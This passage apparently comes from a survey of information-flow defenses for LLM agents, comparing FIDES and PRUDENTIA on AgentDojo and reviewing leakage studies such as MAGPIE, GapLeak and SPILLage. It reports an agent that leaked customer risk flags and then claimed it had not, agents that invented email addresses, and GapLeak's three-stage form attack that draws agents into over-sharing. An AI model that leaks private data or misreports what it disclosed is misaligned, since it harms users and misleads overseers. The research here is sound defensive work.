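| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

In three settings, the checks stopped the basic planner from finishing at least half of the tasks it could otherwise do, and FIDES recovered part of the loss by hiding untrusted data in variables. In the travel setting, the basic planner lost no tasks to the checks, because many of the tools may run after the agent has read untrusted data as long as no confidential information leaks, and none did. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic planner across all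 settings grew from 8% to 16%.

These figures come from policies that are weaker than noninterference and mostly concern integrity, so they don't measure how many tasks noninterference would block. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. Most of the blocked tasks failed because the agent had read such a field before trying to act, and a rule about secrecy alone would have allowed those actions.

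The policies can also allow tasks that strict noninterference forbids, because for some outgoing tools they check only that trusted data led to the call, not whether the recipient may read the contents. The benchmark would then record no loss of utility for those tasks.

Nor does the last column count those tasks, since a data-dependent task can comply with noninterference and a data-independent one can violate it.

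### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like the one above unfairly penalize label checks. These comparisons count a task as failed if the protected agent needs any human approval, but let the unprotected agent act without it. In practice, many companies already require people to approve an unprotected agent's important actions. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for instance, reads files on its own but asks before most other tool calls.

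Human-in-the-loop load measures how often a person has to step in, by counting interventions across all the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k interventions each, so TCR@0 counts only tasks it finishes alone. For agents with label checks, a person has to approve only the calls that break a policy.

On AgentDojo, a basic o3-mini agent that asked about every important action needed 48.2 approvals. Adding label checks reduced that to 32.4, and the agent still completed 62.5% of tasks.

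Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and reduces interventions further by planning around the policies. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the agent has to explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

| Model | Interventions, FIDES | Interventions, PRUDENTIA | Completed alone, FIDES | Completed alone, PRUDENTIA |
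|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about one intervention for every eleven tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about one for every two. But PRUDENTIA requires a capable model. With GPT-4o, it needed intervention three times as often as FIDES, partly because it completed more tasks, and it completed fewer tasks without any.

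The reduction in approvals may not carry over to confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting PRUDENTIA request declassification the same way it requests endorsement, but left it out. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each call instead of clearing a piece of data for general use. That is sensible for Priya's sales figures, which Alex might want to share with one colleague and not another. But it means ten messages containing private data could need ten approvals.

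### What agents share when they decide for themselves

If approvals are too burdensome, a company might trust agents to use their own judgment. In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how well this works when nobody is attacking the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the results for 12 workplace and personal tasks. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three models ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. A separate model judged each run against a list of specific requirements for correctness and safety.

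Depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute, between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. Agents met 80.0% to 100% of individual safety requirements, but a single lapse made a run unsafe. The two institutes sometimes got quite different results. For example, one model scored 58.3% on Singapore's six tasks in Singapore's environment but 35.0% on the same tasks in Korea's.

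Agents could complete a task correctly and still leak confidential information. In one case, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness requirement every time but never completed a fully safe run. In a refund case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then included them in a message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them.

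A bare prohibition would also be inadequate for some of these tasks. In one, an agent passes a new customer's details to two outside companies. The first needs the contract plan and payment status but must not learn the customer's name or address, while the second needs the name and address for a delivery but must not learn the plan or payment status. Strict noninterference forbids both messages, but a list of permitted fields for each recipient would allow the whole task and still forbid the leaks.

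Negotiation makes the boundary harder to draw. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) contains 200 tasks in which three to seven agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal, and private information directly affects what each can accept. In one task, agents negotiate a renewable energy project, and a public official's agent lets slip that a large new development is coming, which the official has promised to keep secret.

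GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of the private information when it had to work out what was sensitive, and 25.0% when the researchers told it what to withhold. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0% and 50.7%, respectively. Most of these leaks were hints and partial disclosures. When told what to withhold, GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0% of the private information.

Leakage tended to be higher when the final proposal met a larger share of the task's requirements. This could mean that disclosure helps agents reach better proposals, or that agents that engage more with the negotiation both achieve more and disclose more. Juneja and colleagues checked that each task has a solution if everyone knows the private facts, but they did not establish how few of those facts the agents need to share. The leak rates may therefore include necessary disclosures as well as careless ones.

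### A form that asks for too much

Websites can make over-sharing worse without planting any hostile instructions. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, studied web forms that ask for something the user has not supplied. Suppose a user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent the item's name, the date and the reason, but the form also asks for an order number. The attack then has three stages:

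1. The agent looks for the missing item in places the user did not authorize it to use, such as the logged-in account.
2. Other private details it comes across there remain in the conversation.
3. The form suggests that optional information, such as another household member's contact details, would help with the request, and the agent fills it in.

The researchers tested job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms with three agent frameworks and models from three companies, running each combination ten times. In completed tasks, agents averaged 36.2% on a score for over-sharing about the user, which combines the share of sensitive categories disclosed with the same share weighted by sensitivity. They also disclosed 38.6% of the details about other people. When the form had no manipulative wording and the user had supplied everything it asked for, agents completed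 83.3% of tasks without any unauthorized disclosure, so the tasks didn't require the leaks.

When an item was missing, some agents made it up. In the job application task, three models guessed the applicant's email address in every run, and every application failed. The models leaked nothing, but any agent that must produce a private fact without consulting it will fail the same way.

Telling agents explicitly what they could access and submit helped only a little. The share of runs that succeeded without unauthorized disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, but total task success fell to 29.8%. A check outside the agent worked much better. Just before submission, a separate model compared each field with the material the user had supplied and cleared any optional field that went beyond it. In tests with three models, over-sharing about the user fell from 32.4% to 1.2% and disclosures about other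 people fell from 43.9% to 1.4%, while task success stayed at 65.0%.

This check is a strict default with a broad exception for required fields, which it never removes. GPT-5.4 still leaked an employer's name and a job title by writing them in a required field about professional experience. The exception also gives the website some control over what the agent releases, because the checker relies on the form itself to identify required fields. A website that marked a relative's phone number as required could probably obtain it. A list of permitted fields set by the user or employer would close that gap.

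Agents can avoid over-sharing even without such a check. *SPILLage* (2026) includes a small test of three commercial browsing agents on ten shopping requests padded with personal details. Perplexity's Comet several times pasted large parts of the conversation into other websites' search boxes, including the user's history of trauma and medication. Brave's agent and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas completed the same tasks using only relevant information. But users can't easily tell whether an agent over-shares, particularly when agents give false assurances about what they have disclosed.

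### Approval fatigue against over-sharing

A strict default prevents these leaks only if people refuse the requests that would cause them. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts start approving them without much thought. In their own experiments, they assume that people approve harmless actions and catch malicious ones. Stanley and colleagues did not test how well people would answer GAAP's questions. The published figures therefore measure how many questions users would have to answer under each design, but not how many leaks their answers would prevent.

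GAAP interrupted its user about twice per task in its 20-task test. That is many more interruptions than PRUDENTIA needed with GPT-5, but most of PRUDENTIA's questions are about whether to trust data, while GAAP's are about who may receive it.

The timing and content of a question also matter. Cheong and colleagues argue that approval just before submission comes too late, because the agent has already collected the sensitive details and the user sees a form that looks complete. They suggest asking when the agent first tries to open an unauthorized source. This would help with an order history the agent doesn't need, but not with the meeting assistant, which has to read the calendar. It would be more useful for that assistant to ask whether this organizer may learn which slots are free.

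Fatigue is thus a reason to ask people fewer and better questions, but only a weak reason to let agents decide alone. When one answer applies to many cases, such as which fields each business partner may receive, software can enforce it without asking again. People can then concentrate on unusual releases and on disclosures that nobody can undo, such as revealing a diagnosis or a planned merger.

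The evidence supports this kind of default more firmly than it supports strict noninterference. GAAP and the form checker block private content that nobody has authorized, and in small tests their agents kept most of their usefulness. Neither is designed to stop every implicit flow. Shahriar and colleagues show that such flows reveal sensitive facts, but no experiment described here measures how many useful tasks an agent would lose if its software blocked every implicit flow. For now, a strict rule on implicit flows is easiest to justify where leaking the secret would do serious harm and the agent takes few public actions.

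The burden also depends on how often real tasks need private data to reach outsiders, and there seems to be no published count. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo tasks comes closest, but it measures what a planner must know. The Singapore and Korea tasks and MAGPIE don't show how often this happens either, because the researchers chose those tasks to put private information at risk. For an agent given 40 tasks a day, approving each release by hand would mean two decisions a day if one task in 20 needed a release, but at least 20 if half did. At the higher rate, most releases would have to follow rules that someone wrote in advance.
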